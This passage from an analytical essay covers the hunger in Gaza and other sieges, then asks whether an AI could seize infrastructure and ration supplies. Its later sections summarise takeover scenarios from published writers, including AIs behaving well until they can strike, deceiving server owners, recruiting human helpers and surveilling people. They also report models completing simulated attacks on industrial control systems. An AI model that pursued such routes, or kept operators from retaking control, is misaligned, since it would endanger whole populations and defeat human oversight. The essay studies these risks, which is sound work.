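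An analysis that the committee cites estimated that the stocks Gaza built up during a ceasefire early in 2025 ran out by 14 July. They had lasted more than four months, although nothing arrived in the first eleven weeks. The food in a German city's shops and kitchens would probably last a week. Gaza's lasted far longer mainly because large deliveries had arrived just before the cut-off and people were already eating little. By July, deliveries and local production provided an estimated 1,394 kilocalories per person per day, about two thirds of the recommended minimum. In the formula, *a* + *p* was about 0.66*c*, with no stocks left.

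Almost none of the 0.66 came from Gaza's own farms. Before the war, those farms supplied eggs, milk, poultry and other food, but Gaza was already a major food importer. By late July 2025, only 1.5 per cent of the cropland was both undamaged and accessible, and 1.4 per cent of the poultry had survived when last counted in February. Fishing had largely stopped. The war had also destroyed many solar panels and pumps, the kind of equipment that made desert farmers in Helmand harder to cut off.

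Aid agencies had enough food in their supply chains to feed everyone in Gaza for at least three months. Much of it was just across the border, and some was going bad while the agencies waited for permission to bring it in.

Payment failures made the shortage worse. Most small traders accepted only cash, and no new banknotes were coming in. People with money in a bank account paid a commission of 45 to 50 per cent to turn it into cash. Internet outages prevented more than a fifth of vendors with electronic wallets from using them. As a result, even a family with savings could be unable to buy food that was on sale nearby.

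People sold their belongings, begged, took food from trucks, ate at communal kitchens and went without food so that their children could eat. About 80 per cent of households reported safety risks when looking for food, and many people died near distribution sites. The committee reported large-scale killing of civilians who were trying to reach food. Israel's army said its soldiers fired warning shots or fired at people who threatened them, and it disputed the reported numbers of dead.

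### The famine finding and Israel's objections

On 22 August 2025, the IPC Famine Review Committee concluded that there was famine "with reasonable evidence" in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. It also projected famine in Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis by the end of September. According to the Food Security Cluster (2025), which coordinates food aid, over half a million people across the Gaza Strip were already in catastrophic conditions, the household equivalent of famine, and that number was projected to reach 641,000 by the end of September.

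A famine classification normally requires that at least a fifth of households have an extreme lack of food, at least 30 per cent of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 are dying each day from hunger or from hunger combined with disease. "Reasonable evidence" of famine means that two of these conditions have been shown and analysts judge that the third has probably been met.

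*Politics Disguised as Science* (2025), by COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, rejects the finding. COGAT is the Israeli military body that manages supplies to Gaza, so it was defending its own conduct, but some of the paper's objections are specific enough to assess.

The 30 per cent threshold for malnutrition refers to children's weight for their height. Gaza had no survey of this kind, so the IPC Famine Review Committee used screenings of arm circumference, which usually identify fewer children, and lowered the threshold to 15 per cent. That is reasonable if the weight measure finds about 1.9 times as many cases, since 30/1.9 is 15.8. COGAT and the ministry calculate a ratio of about 1.3, which would put the threshold at 23 per cent. *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025) defends the 1.9 ratio, which comes from comparing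 median rates in nine surveys from the Middle East, but admits that other methods give somewhat different ratios. The committee had used the same 15 per cent threshold in all five of its Gaza reviews, and in four of them it did not put malnutrition in Phase 5.

COGAT and the ministry say the full July data, from over 15,700 children, gave a malnutrition rate of 12.2 per cent. They also say many of the children came from hospitals and feeding programmes, where malnutrition is more common. The committee used a later, larger dataset. It argues that screenings probably understate malnutrition, because they are meant to find new cases and leave out children already in treatment. Both biases are plausible, and without a random survey nobody can be sure which was larger.

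The most serious objection concerns deaths. COGAT and the ministry calculate that at the famine threshold, 100 to 200 people should have been dying of malnutrition each day. Gaza's health ministry was recording far fewer. Many deaths from hunger and disease go unrecorded when hospitals and families are under bombardment, but the gap was large, and the committee had to infer that mortality had probably reached the threshold.

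Israel and the IPC also disagreed over how much food was entering. Israel's foreign ministry said the IPC relied mainly on data about UN trucks, which made up only 20 per cent of the total. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the IPC replied that it also counted commercial trucks and used COGAT's own data.

The committee reaffirmed its finding in December 2025. De Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey write in *Rethinking current famine classification* that the IPC retracted it that month, but this seems to be a mistake. The IPC had found that conditions were no longer at famine level, which is compatible with a famine in August. Their better point is that using a single death rate as the threshold for every country can hide what a famine does to people.

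There is little doubt that hunger in Gaza was severe, whether or not the word "famine" was justified, and that it rose and fell with the deliveries Israel allowed. The committee describes a cycle in which supplies were restricted, malnutrition rose, the IPC issued a warning and Israel let in more food for a few months. Israel could increase or reduce the supply, but foreign governments reacted whenever it cut deliveries too far.

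### The ceasefire, and Hamas in late 2026

Hamas kept fighting through the months of worst hunger. In July 2025, its fighters killed five Israeli soldiers with roadside bombs in Beit Hanoun, a town where Israel's army had fought since the start of the war. American officials had told members of Congress in January that Hamas had recruited 10,000 to 15,000 people since the war began, perhaps as many as it had lost, though many recruits had little training.

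The United States brokered a ceasefire that took effect on 10 October 2025. Within days, Hamas released the last 20 living hostages and Israel freed nearly 2,000 Palestinian prisoners and detainees. Israel kept its troops in about half of Gaza. Aid increased quickly, and the number of people in catastrophic conditions had fallen to about 100,000 by the end of November, according to a second report in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

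The improvement depended on continued deliveries. IPC's *Gaza Strip* (2026), published in July, projected that 1.4 million people, 67 per cent of the population, would face crisis conditions or worse in the second half of the year, rising to 1.9 million without food aid. Eighty-three per cent of households had no source of income. COGAT rejected this report too, telling Ynet that its methods were flawed and that it ignored official Israeli data.

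The ceasefire left Hamas's weapons for later negotiations. In July 2026, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Hamas Moving Towards Gaza Disarmament Deal* carried an AFP report that talks in Cairo were making progress. On the same day, the Board of Peace, the body under President Trump that oversees the ceasefire plan, announced a 15-point roadmap. The board's envoy said in August that Hamas and other factions had agreed "for the first time" to hand over their weapons and the government of Gaza, according to *Hamas says Israel's ISF approval must not distract from ceasefire* in Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper that is strongly hostile to Israel but also reports its position. Netanyahu rejected the roadmap because it called for Israel to withdraw in stages as Hamas disarmed, and he wanted complete disarmament first.

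Little disarmament seems to have followed. On 10 November, Netanyahu's office said that Hamas had "not surrendered a single weapon" (JNS, *Israel*, 2026). At the end of the month, Israel agreed to let a small international force into Gaza to disarm Hamas. Hamas called for a "genuine ceasefire" (Scripps News, *Hamas calls for 'genuine ceasefire' in Gaza*, 2026) and repeated its commitment to disarm (Magdy and Hadjicostis, *Hamas urges real ceasefire in Gaza and repeats commitment to disarm*, 2026).

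By then Hamas was much weaker than in 2023. Israel had killed most of Hamas's senior commanders and many thousands of its fighters. Israeli troops had extended their control to about two thirds of Gaza, according to Soha's *Israel* (2026), a Vietnamese summary of other outlets' reports. Gaza's health ministry counted at least 1,720 Palestinians killed since the ceasefire began. Hamas still had its weapons and some authority in the rest of Gaza, where Israel accused it of taxing trade.

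Hunger may have helped persuade Hamas to accept the ceasefire, but there were other likely reasons. According to the health ministry, two years of bombing had killed more than 60,000 people. Hamas's allies in Lebanon and Iran had suffered heavy defeats, and Egypt, Qatar and Turkey were pressing it to accept. Hunger also put pressure on Israel, whose allies were increasingly unwilling to defend the restrictions. By August 2025 the lack of food in Gaza was probably doing more to reduce Israel's support abroad than to reduce the number of Hamas fighters.

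### How fighters eat while civilians go hungry

An armed group of 25,000, roughly the size most estimates gave Hamas before the war, would be about 1.2 per cent of Gaza's population. At a kilogram of food each, its members would need 25 tonnes a day, which is one or two truckloads. If deliveries fell to two thirds of the minimum, the fighters could still eat fully with 1.8 per cent of what arrived. If deliveries fell to a tenth of the minimum, everyone else would be starving, but the fighters would still need only 12 per cent.

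Fighters can get this share by storing food before the fighting starts, as Hamas is widely thought to have done in its tunnels. They can also buy it, because an organization with cash can outbid a family without any, or they can eat at home, tax trade or steal.

Israel has long said that Hamas steals aid on a large scale, but the evidence is disputed. FDD (2025), an American think tank critical of the IPC, cites UN data showing that 87 per cent of aid trucks failed to reach their destination. But according to the IPC Famine Review Committee, the UN's category of "intercepted" aid includes food taken peacefully by hungry crowds as well as food taken by force by armed men. Reuters reported in July 2025 that an internal US government analysis of 156 thefts or losses of US-funded supplies had found no evidence of systematic theft by Hamas. The State Department disputed that conclusion.

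Taxing merchants is easier than stealing, and it leaves less evidence. According to JNS, COGAT said in October 2026 that Hamas was demanding about $3,200 per commercial truck and had made merchants sell about 30 per cent of their goods for cash. The IPC had reported an average of nearly 100 commercial trucks a day. The full tax on all of them would have raised about $320,000 a day, or nearly $13 for each of 25,000 fighters. This is a maximum based on one side's claim, and COGAT also said the merchants had suspended shipments in protest.

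Fighters elsewhere also used their position to control supplies. In August 2022 the World Food Programme said that Tigrayan forces had taken 570,000 litres of its fuel from a warehouse in Mekelle. Tigrayan officials said they had earlier lent the agency fuel and were taking it back. In Sarajevo the army controlled the tunnel, so it could decide when to give weapons priority over flour.

The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a private organization with American and Israeli support, came closest to selective denial in these wars. From May 2025 it gave out food at a few guarded sites, partly to keep supplies from Hamas. According to the IPC Famine Review Committee, it served whoever arrived first, and the sites opened for an average of only 23 minutes a day between late May and early July. Fit young men could reach the food most easily, while people who were old, ill or weak from hunger often got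 nothing. Nothing stopped a fighter's brother from collecting a box and taking it home. The foundation closed in November 2025.

### Suffering, surrender and the end of armed action

| Case | Civilian suffering from the cut-off | Political result | Armed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarajevo | Severe shortages, little outright starvation | No surrender of the city | Continued until a general peace in 1995 |
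| Tigray | Widespread hunger, with a death toll that nobody knows | Leaders accepted most federal terms in November 2022 | Main war ended, but many fighters kept their arms |
| Ukraine | Cold and darkness for millions, but enough food | No surrender by late 2026 | Continues |
| Gaza | Famine by the IPC's finding, which Israel disputes | Ceasefire, then an agreement in principle to disarm | Much reduced, but Hamas is still armed |

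Civilians suffered in all four cases, but in none did a shortage of essentials alone clearly produce surrender or stop the fighting. The populations of Tigray and Gaza suffered most, and their leaders conceded most. Deprivation may force concessions when it is severe enough, but those leaders had also lost the most on the battlefield. With only four cases, all involving heavy fighting, there is no good way to separate the effect of deprivation from that of military losses.

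The comparison also gives little support to the idea that farmers necessarily hold out longer than city people. The leaders of largely rural Tigray signed a ceasefire after two years of war, while Sarajevo's held out for more than three. Outside supply explains much of this difference. The UN flew food into Sarajevo for most of the siege, but Tigray went months without an aid convoy.

### Outside supplies and outside pressure

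None of these populations was completely cut off for long. Gaza's eleven weeks without food deliveries came straight after a ceasefire during which people could stock up. The attackers also could not ignore the rest of the world. The Bosnian Serbs risked NATO air strikes, Ethiopia needed foreign loans, and Israel depended on American weapons. Russia was the least constrained, but it could not close Ukraine's western border without risking a war with NATO. An enemy with no allies to lose and no foreign airlift to worry about could have kept supplies at zero until stockpiles ran out.

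Hunger has ended resistance in other modern sieges. During the Syrian civil war, government forces surrounded and bombed opposition-held towns and kept out food and medicine. UN investigators called this "surrender or starve". The old city of Homs gave in during 2014, and Daraya, a suburb of Damascus, did so in August 2016 after nearly four years. In Ukraine, Russian troops encircled Mariupol in March 2022 and cut it off from power, water and deliveries. The last defenders, about 2,400 by Russia's count, held out in tunnels under a steelworks until May, when they surrendered with food and medicine running short.

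These places were much smaller than Gaza or Tigray, and their attackers surrounded them with troops and shelled them. The fighters in Homs and Daraya also had somewhere to go. The Syrian government bused them to areas the opposition still held, where many went on fighting.

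## How much infrastructure AI systems control today

The armies that cut off Gaza, Tigray and Mariupol used soldiers to hold the roads and borders. An AI without an army would have to cut off a population through its supply systems. The third premise of the reply to Patel is that an AI could gain control of those systems.

To have infrastructure control, and not merely the ability to interrupt a service, an AI would need four things:

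1. access to the controls
2. the ability to keep human operators from taking them back
3. the ability to choose who is served
4. the ability to keep the system repaired

An attacker can do a lot of harm with only some of these abilities. The Bosnian Serbs could shut off Sarajevo's utilities but had to bargain over repairs. Russia can destroy Ukrainian substations but can't decide which flats in Kyiv get heat. Cuba's electricity utility has all four abilities, though it is struggling badly with repairs.

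In the preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly treat access and persistence as separate conditions for a catastrophe caused by an autonomous AI. They also argue that delegating decisions to AI is not yet a permanent loss of human control, because people may still be able to replace the system or change the arrangement.

Interrupting a service requires only access to the systems that run it, sometimes for just a few minutes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a possible AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. Such an attack would be disastrous for the country, but it would leave no services to ration.

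### Electricity and water

Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers. The best official account of AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the American cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from seven countries, including the United States.

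The list arranges uses of AI by how close they are to the equipment. Some modern controllers run small, pre-trained models that detect faults, balance loads or keep a process in a safe state. At the next levels up, predictive models look for early signs of failure and recommend actions to operators. The list places large language models, the kind behind chatbots, mostly in business offices. It mixes established uses with potential ones, so it is a poor guide to how common each is.

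The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and to make sure any process using AI can revert to ordinary automation or manual operation. They prefer that a plant send its data out to an AI system rather than give that system access to the plant's own systems. They also think language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions.

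Utilities don't have to follow this advice, and the equipment on the market may lead them to ignore it. CISA and its partner agencies say equipment makers increasingly build AI into their products, some of which may need an internet connection to work. The agencies expect future devices to include AI that can modify controls, and they advise buyers to insist on being able to turn such features off.

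Grid operators use machine learning mainly for forecasting. Britain's grid operator, for example, has worked with the non-profit Open Climate Fix to predict solar output, because an operator that overestimates it has to find replacement power quickly. In many electricity markets, software already calculates every five minutes which power stations should run and sends them instructions, while other software adjusts some generators every few seconds. Most of this software uses conventional optimization and control, whose rules engineers can inspect.

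Some large batteries are an exception. Their owners let software such as Tesla's Autobidder decide when to charge and sell, so the software directs the flow of power. But the owner can switch it off, and grid operators generally have emergency powers to overrule it.

Water companies use machine learning to predict demand, find leaks and schedule pumps. Water towers and reservoirs often hold enough water to give staff a few hours to deal with a failure. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran disabled a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff ran the station by hand, and customers did not lose water. In April 2025, hackers opened a valve at a small Norwegian dam, and staff did not notice for about four hours. The dam mainly served a fish farm, and nobody was hurt.

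AI's small role in control rooms gives utilities only limited protection from an AI attack. Ordinary computers already open breakers and start pumps, and an AI that broke into them could give the same commands even if the utility had never installed AI.

### Food that is present but undeliverable

In the grocery trade, AI is mostly advisory. Fortune (2024) describes systems that use past sales to recommend how much of each product a shop should order, and cites a World Wildlife Fund study in which such software cut food waste by 14.8 per cent per shop. A manager with thousands of products probably accepts most of the recommendations without checking them closely, which gives the software some practical control over what arrives, though the manager can still order more.

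Food shipments also need approval from software. Alzuhair (2026) argues in *Replacing humans with machines is leaving truckloads of food stranded and unusable* that a shipment can't be released, insured or legally sold if digital systems can't confirm it, even if the truck is full and the driver is waiting. In his view, companies are dropping paper procedures as too expensive and no longer train staff to override the software.

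The claim has circulated widely, but it comes from a single short article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, published in February 2026. Durham University, where Alzuhair is a doctoral candidate in business, republished the article, and SciTechDaily adapted it under a headline in which the truckloads were left "to rot". Neither version adds evidence to the original argument.

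The headlines also go further than the article. Alzuhair calls his scenario of frozen approvals a stress test "rather than a prediction". His clearest real case is the 2021 ransomware attack on JBS, the world's largest meat company, which stopped work at plants even though the animals, staff and buildings were available. Some Australian farmers overrode the systems. JBS paid an $11 million ransom, and nearly all its plants were running again within about four days.

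He also writes that records and physical stock start to diverge within days, and that staff have to intervene by hand after about 72 hours. He bases this on previous incidents but doesn't name them, so the 72-hour figure is best treated as rough.

The 2025 cyberattack on Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, suggests that food shops can still operate manually, but poorly. The company stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks. Staff in its food business went back to pen and paper, some shelves were empty, and more food went to waste. Customers could still buy groceries in its shops and at other supermarkets. An attack on all the large chains at once would be much worse, because none of them could cover for the others.

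Approval systems can hold up food deliveries largely because people obey them. A driver can open the back of a truck without a release code, and hungry people would presumably take the food without waiting for an insurer's approval. In an emergency, governments can also suspend the rules or requisition the food. The software could therefore cause serious disruption for several days, but to keep food from people for months, an AI would need some way to stop them from taking it. Food is harder to get out of the most automated warehouses, where robots fetch crates from densely packed stacks that people can't easily reach.

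Driverless trucks would remove another human from the supply chain, but few carry food yet. Aurora, an American company, began commercial driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025. The United States has about two million heavy-truck drivers, and even a thousand driverless trucks running day and night would do the work of only a few thousand of them.

Robot vehicles also depend on the networks around them. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Human drivers mostly managed, but many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the junctions and blocked traffic, and the company had to suspend its service.

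### Payments and telecoms

AI comes closest to selective denial in payments, where a bank's system can refuse one person while the next customer in the queue pays normally. When someone pays by card, a machine-learning model usually estimates the risk of fraud in a fraction of a second, and the system may refuse the payment on that basis.

Bank staff set the rules for declining payments but can't review each refusal. If a bank's system declined 50,000 payments a day, and checking each took five minutes, the bank would need about 520 people working eight-hour days. Instead, customers phone the bank, use another card or pay cash.

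This is real power over individuals, but the bank can take it back by switching the model off and accepting more fraud, or by returning to simpler rules. An AI would have control only if it could stop the bank from doing so, and the bank's engineers can usually get into the building where the computers are. Cash also limits this power, though less in countries where few people carry it. In Gaza and Tigray, where people did use cash, a shortage of notes caused great hardship.

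Telecoms companies use AI to predict faults, tune antennas and power down parts of the network at night. The TM Forum, an industry association, grades networks from level 0, fully manual, to level 5, fully autonomous, and several large operators have been aiming for level 4. Operators can already cut off a single customer, for example over an unpaid bill.

Modern phone networks carry too many calls for switchboard operators to connect by hand, so manual fallback means sending engineers to restart or replace equipment. When a routine software change took down the network of the Australian operator Optus in November 2023, about ten million customers lost service, some for as long as 14 hours, partly because engineers had to visit sites around the country. A deliberate lockout that also cut off the engineers' phones would probably last longer.

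| Service | What AI mainly does | How people can take over | Whom the controls can single out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Forecasts, maintenance alerts, some battery trading | Switch breakers at substations | Districts, or single homes with remotely switched meters |
| Water | Demand forecasts, leak detection, pump scheduling | Run pumps and valves on site | Districts; single homes usually need a visit |
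| Food | Ordering advice, warehouse robots, a few trucks | Paper orders, human drivers | Shops and online customers, but not who eats the food |
| Payments | Fraud checks and automatic refusals | Change the rules, use cash | Single accounts |
| Telecoms | Fault prediction, network tuning | Restart or replace equipment on site | Single phones |

Most services whose controls can target individuals are not essential for survival. An AI that controlled payments could stop a known rebel from buying bread, but he could still share his family's bread.

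### The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine, all within half an hour. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the official American account, draws on interviews with company staff. The United States later attributed the attack to hackers working for the Russian state.

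The attackers also wrecked some of the digital controls the companies needed to restart the system remotely, according to E&E News, an American energy news service. But the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times. Crews drove out, switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, reported that all service was back in three to six hours.

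For a while the attackers kept the operators from using their own screens, but they couldn't stop them from going to the substations and restoring power by hand. The companies then had to run the grid without their usual control system, which was still infected. They could supply customers, but they could see less of what was happening on the lines and were more likely to make mistakes. A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour before engineers there also restored power by hand.

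How much an interruption matters depends on how often the attacker can repeat it as well as on how fast crews respond. If each attack leaves people without power for r hours, and the power then stays on for w hours until the next attack, the share of time without power is

r / (r + w)

One six-hour blackout a year would leave people without power less than 0.1 per cent of the time. If the attacker could cause one every day, that would rise to 25 per cent. That would be miserable, but in October 2026 much of Cuba was without power for more than 20 hours a day. One attack a day would cause as much deprivation only if restoration took over 20 hours instead of six. Repeated attacks would also give the defenders reason to leave the remote controls disconnected and keep crews at the substations.

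### Whether there are still enough crews

Some countries probably could not respond as Ukraine did. SANS warned that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. Brink News' *Utilities Cybersecurity* quotes an expert who thinks companies in industrialized countries would have a harder time because they lack enough experienced people to send out. Ukrainian crews often dealt with equipment failures, so they had the trucks and were used to operating switches by hand.

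These warnings are several years old and rest on expert judgement. A count of how many substations each utility could staff at once would be better evidence, but none seems to be public. Automation has presumably not increased that number. CISA and its co-authors now list the loss of manual skills as a risk of relying on AI, and recommend training operators to check the AI's output against other instruments and their own senses.

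Restoring power by hand takes far fewer people than running a grid by hand. A hypothetical utility with 100 qualified workers, sent out in pairs, could visit all 600 of its substations in 12 hours if each visit took an hour, including the drive. Keeping one person at every substation day and night would take 2,520 workers, since a week has 168 hours and each person would work 40. In practice, the utility would leave many smaller substations unattended and switch them only when necessary, but staffing even a quarter of the 600 would take 630 people.

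American utilities have a lot of practice with storms. After a major hurricane, tens of thousands of workers from other states come to help repair the lines. Their help would be less useful if every state had the same problem at once, and a line worker who can replace a pole is not necessarily qualified to run a substation without instructions from a control room. Still, the skills overlap, and it is an exaggeration to say that nobody knows how to run the grid by hand any more.

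Ukraine has provided further evidence for manual fallback since 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine’s Electric Grid* reports that some observers think the grid has been resilient to cyberattacks partly because its operators are skilled at using manual controls when they can't fully see what the system is doing. Those observers also credit good security habits and foreign technical help, so it is hard to say how much the manual skill contributed.

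Other countries are rehearsing for such attacks, though not always with the people who would have to respond. At Locked Shields, a large cyber-defence exercise held in Tallinn, teams have to keep infrastructure working while an attacker is already inside the system. SANS reports that almost all participants are military and that most do not work with industrial controls day to day.

### AI models in simulated cyberattacks

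An AI might gain access to infrastructure controls even if operators don't grant it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can carry out attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that include industrial controls as well as office systems.

The office range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and the institute estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the industrial range, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

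| Model and date of report | Office network | Industrial controls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

The results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gave an earlier count of 2 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the office range and reported that the model had not completed the industrial range.

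AISI explained that the model failed on Cooling Tower in April because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range, so the failure was not good evidence that industrial controls are hard for AI. A few weeks later, the newer version completed the whole range in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

These ranges are easier than most real targets. They represent small networks where the attacker already has a foothold, nobody is defending, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. In July 2026, AISI still described its ranges as lacking active defenders and defensive tools. But the institute had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. The best models in late 2026 are probably better at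 these attacks than the table suggests.

Real grids also differ from one another. In 2016, Marcus Sachs, then a security official at the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, argued that the grid's varied technologies and many owners made it hard to take down all at once (The Christian Science Monitor, *What companies and the government can learn from the Ukraine grid cyberattack*). This variety may protect less against AI, because many copies of a model could study many companies at the same time, which human hackers can't do.

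Companies with different owners also often rely on the same software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at banks, airlines and hospitals. Staff had to fix many of the computers one at a time, but most organizations were working again within days.

Completing Cooling Tower shows that an AI can gain access to a simulated plant. The test had no engineers who could drive to the site and switch the equipment to manual, so it provides almost no evidence about whether an AI could keep them out.

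### Keeping a captured system running

The repair requirement is probably the furthest from being met. Networks break all the time, even when no one attacks them. Trees fall on power lines, water mains burst, and warehouse robots jam. People find and fix nearly all of these faults, using trucks, spare parts and often unwritten knowledge of the local equipment. Robots can inspect some lines and pipes, but no utility could hand over its repairs to them.

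The Congressional Research Service notes that Russian strikes have concentrated on substations and large transformers, which are hard to replace. A new transformer can take two years or more to arrive because few factories make them and each unit is largely built to order. To ration electricity, an AI would have to keep those factories supplied, move transformers weighing several hundred tonnes by road or rail, and get someone to install them.

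An AI could hide its control for a while, so that repair crews kept working without knowing who they worked for. Once it began refusing service to people, the crews would have reason to ask who gave the order. The AI would then have to persuade, pay or threaten them, or find other people to do the work.

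## Arguments about AI rule over a dependent population

No AI has ever ruled people against their will, so writers who argue about whether one could must reason about hypothetical systems. Their conclusions depend mostly on what they assume about how capable the AI is, what it already controls and whether it needs human help. Few of them say much about food or electricity.

### Shulman's reply to Patel

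When Patel raised the Taliban and the Viet Cong, Shulman assumed in his answer that the AI had already won most of the contest. In his scenario, the government had surrendered, and the AI had military command of the skies and enough cognitive labour to go through everyone's audio and video.

Shulman said that insurgency "is not the way to avoid an AI takeover." American forces could destroy any fixed position in Vietnam or Afghanistan, he pointed out, but ethical, legal and reputational constraints made it hard for them to suppress violence by individuals living among the population. He thought an AI would be "overwhelmingly strong" at this, noting that billions of smartphones already contain cameras and microphones. He also mentioned an idea from *Life 3.0*, a book by the physicist Max Tegmark, in which people carry a device that an AI can use to kill them. Satellites and other sensors would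 find anyone without one.

This argument applies equally to people who grow their own food, since an AI that can find and kill any individual can kill them too. If Shulman's assumptions hold, Patel's analogy fails whether or not modern populations depend on networks, so the reply about infrastructure is unnecessary.

The two wars give Shulman's argument some support. The strategic hamlets in South Vietnam failed partly because officials could not tell guerrillas from other farmers. An occupier who could identify the guerrillas could have arrested them or stopped their rations without punishing everyone else. Surveillance matters more than a lack of restraint, since the Soviet army showed much less restraint in Afghanistan and still did not suppress the mujahideen.

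However, the cheapest way to watch everyone is through the phones they already carry, which need charging and working masts. An AI that blacked out a rebellious district would lose most of its microphones there within a day or so. A farmer can also leave his phone at home. In either case, the AI would need its own drones and sensors, along with machines or people to charge and repair them. Off-grid people would therefore be somewhat harder to watch, whether or not they grew their own food.

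### AIs throughout the economy

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a more gradual route to takeover in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes, without defending it in the post, that people keep building AIs that want to overthrow humanity and that these AIs coordinate to do it. He also assumes that each AI can do anything a person working remotely can do, but is no more intelligent than a person.

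The danger in this version comes from the number of AIs. Karnofsky supposes that training such a system takes 10³⁰ computing operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers used for training could then provide 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, enough for the developer to run about 300 million copies for a year. That number is equal to around 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The AIs could also earn money to rent more computers.

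His figure also allows a rough check on the surveillance Shulman describes. If 300 million copies did nothing but watch people, each would watch about 27. Simpler software could do most of the listening and pass on only the suspicious parts. Labour would therefore probably not be the main limit, and getting a working sensor near every person might be harder than supplying the labour.

Karnofsky expects companies to use AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable, and possibly to give them control of many robots and weapons. The AIs would mostly behave well while they waited for an opportunity to take over. People who discovered the plan could attack or switch off the few places where most of the servers are, so the AIs would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers and factories safely. Human allies might rent it for them in return for money or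 promises, or because they were threatened. The AIs might also deceive a company into thinking that its servers were doing ordinary work.

The dependence that matters in this argument is on AI labour. If AIs around the world stopped cooperating, people could shut them down, but would then lose the work they had handed over to them. Karnofsky doesn't suggest that the AIs would starve anyone. His scenario also requires AI to be much more integrated than it is today, when utilities and food distributors use it mostly for forecasting and advice.

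The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith comes closer to the reply to Patel in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make plans, understand how gaining power would help those plans, and seek power in ways their designers did not intend. Automated infrastructure would be easier for such a system to control than infrastructure that needs human labour, though the system might also get people to work for it. He lists both attacks on food, water, air and energy and indifference to them among the ways such a system could do great harm. But he doesn't estimate how long a population could hold out.

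Carlsmith's account of why people would deploy such systems helps explain how the systems might gain control of infrastructure. The likelier mistake is to install an AI that performs very well in tests, since nobody would knowingly install one that was obviously useless or disobedient. He compares this to breeding chimpanzees cleverer than people, which will design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment. Even people who knew that the chimpanzees might seize power would find it hard to stop using them.

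A utility could lose its ability to run the grid by hand in the same way. If AI runs the grid more cheaply for ten years, managers will be tempted to stop paying for crews who can do it manually. The AI would not need to do anything hostile until those crews were gone. This is not inevitable. Carlsmith himself notes that competition among drug companies has not destroyed drug safety, possibly because of regulation and legal liability. Regulators could similarly require utilities to keep enough crews and rehearse with them.

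### Superintelligence and the missing steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assume a more capable opponent than Karnofsky does. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they suppose that a company uses methods like today's to build an AI far better than humans at every kind of thinking, and that the AI ends up with goals nobody chose. Their chapter on the resulting conflict is called "We'd Lose". They argue that such an AI could develop a decisive technological advantage, and that people would not be safe just because it was inside a computer, since it could get money and human helpers.

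If an AI had weapons that nobody could counter, control of the food supply would matter little, because the AI would not have to wait for a city to go hungry. Farmers and city dwellers would be equally badly off.

Their confidence rests partly on a comparison with chess. A beginner can be sure that the best program will beat him without being able to say how. Patel put this argument to Shulman on Yudkowsky's behalf. Shulman replied that people can still explain that strong players win by building a better position and then using it to capture pieces, and that a likely event should not be hard to outline.

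The chess comparison also leaves out the starting position. A chess program begins with as many pieces as its opponent, but an AI would begin with servers that people own, power and repair. Great intelligence might well overcome this disadvantage, quickly or slowly, but until then it would matter who could run the grid.

Sienicki and Sienicki require a separate argument for each step from a failure to a permanent loss. They assume no particular kind of AI, and they distinguish three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilization can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They argue that widespread infrastructure failure would not by itself establish any of these, because people live in many different places and circumstances, and some could adapt. They add that a failure to recover within a few years does not show that recovery is impossible.

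This is a reasonable standard, and the blackouts in Puerto Rico and Cuba fit it, but it addresses the threat of destruction better than the threat of rationing. Sienicki and Sienicki also say that people could permanently lose their influence while remaining alive and even prosperous. An AI that kept the power on and decided who received it might cause this without a disaster.

### Local defences and robot armies

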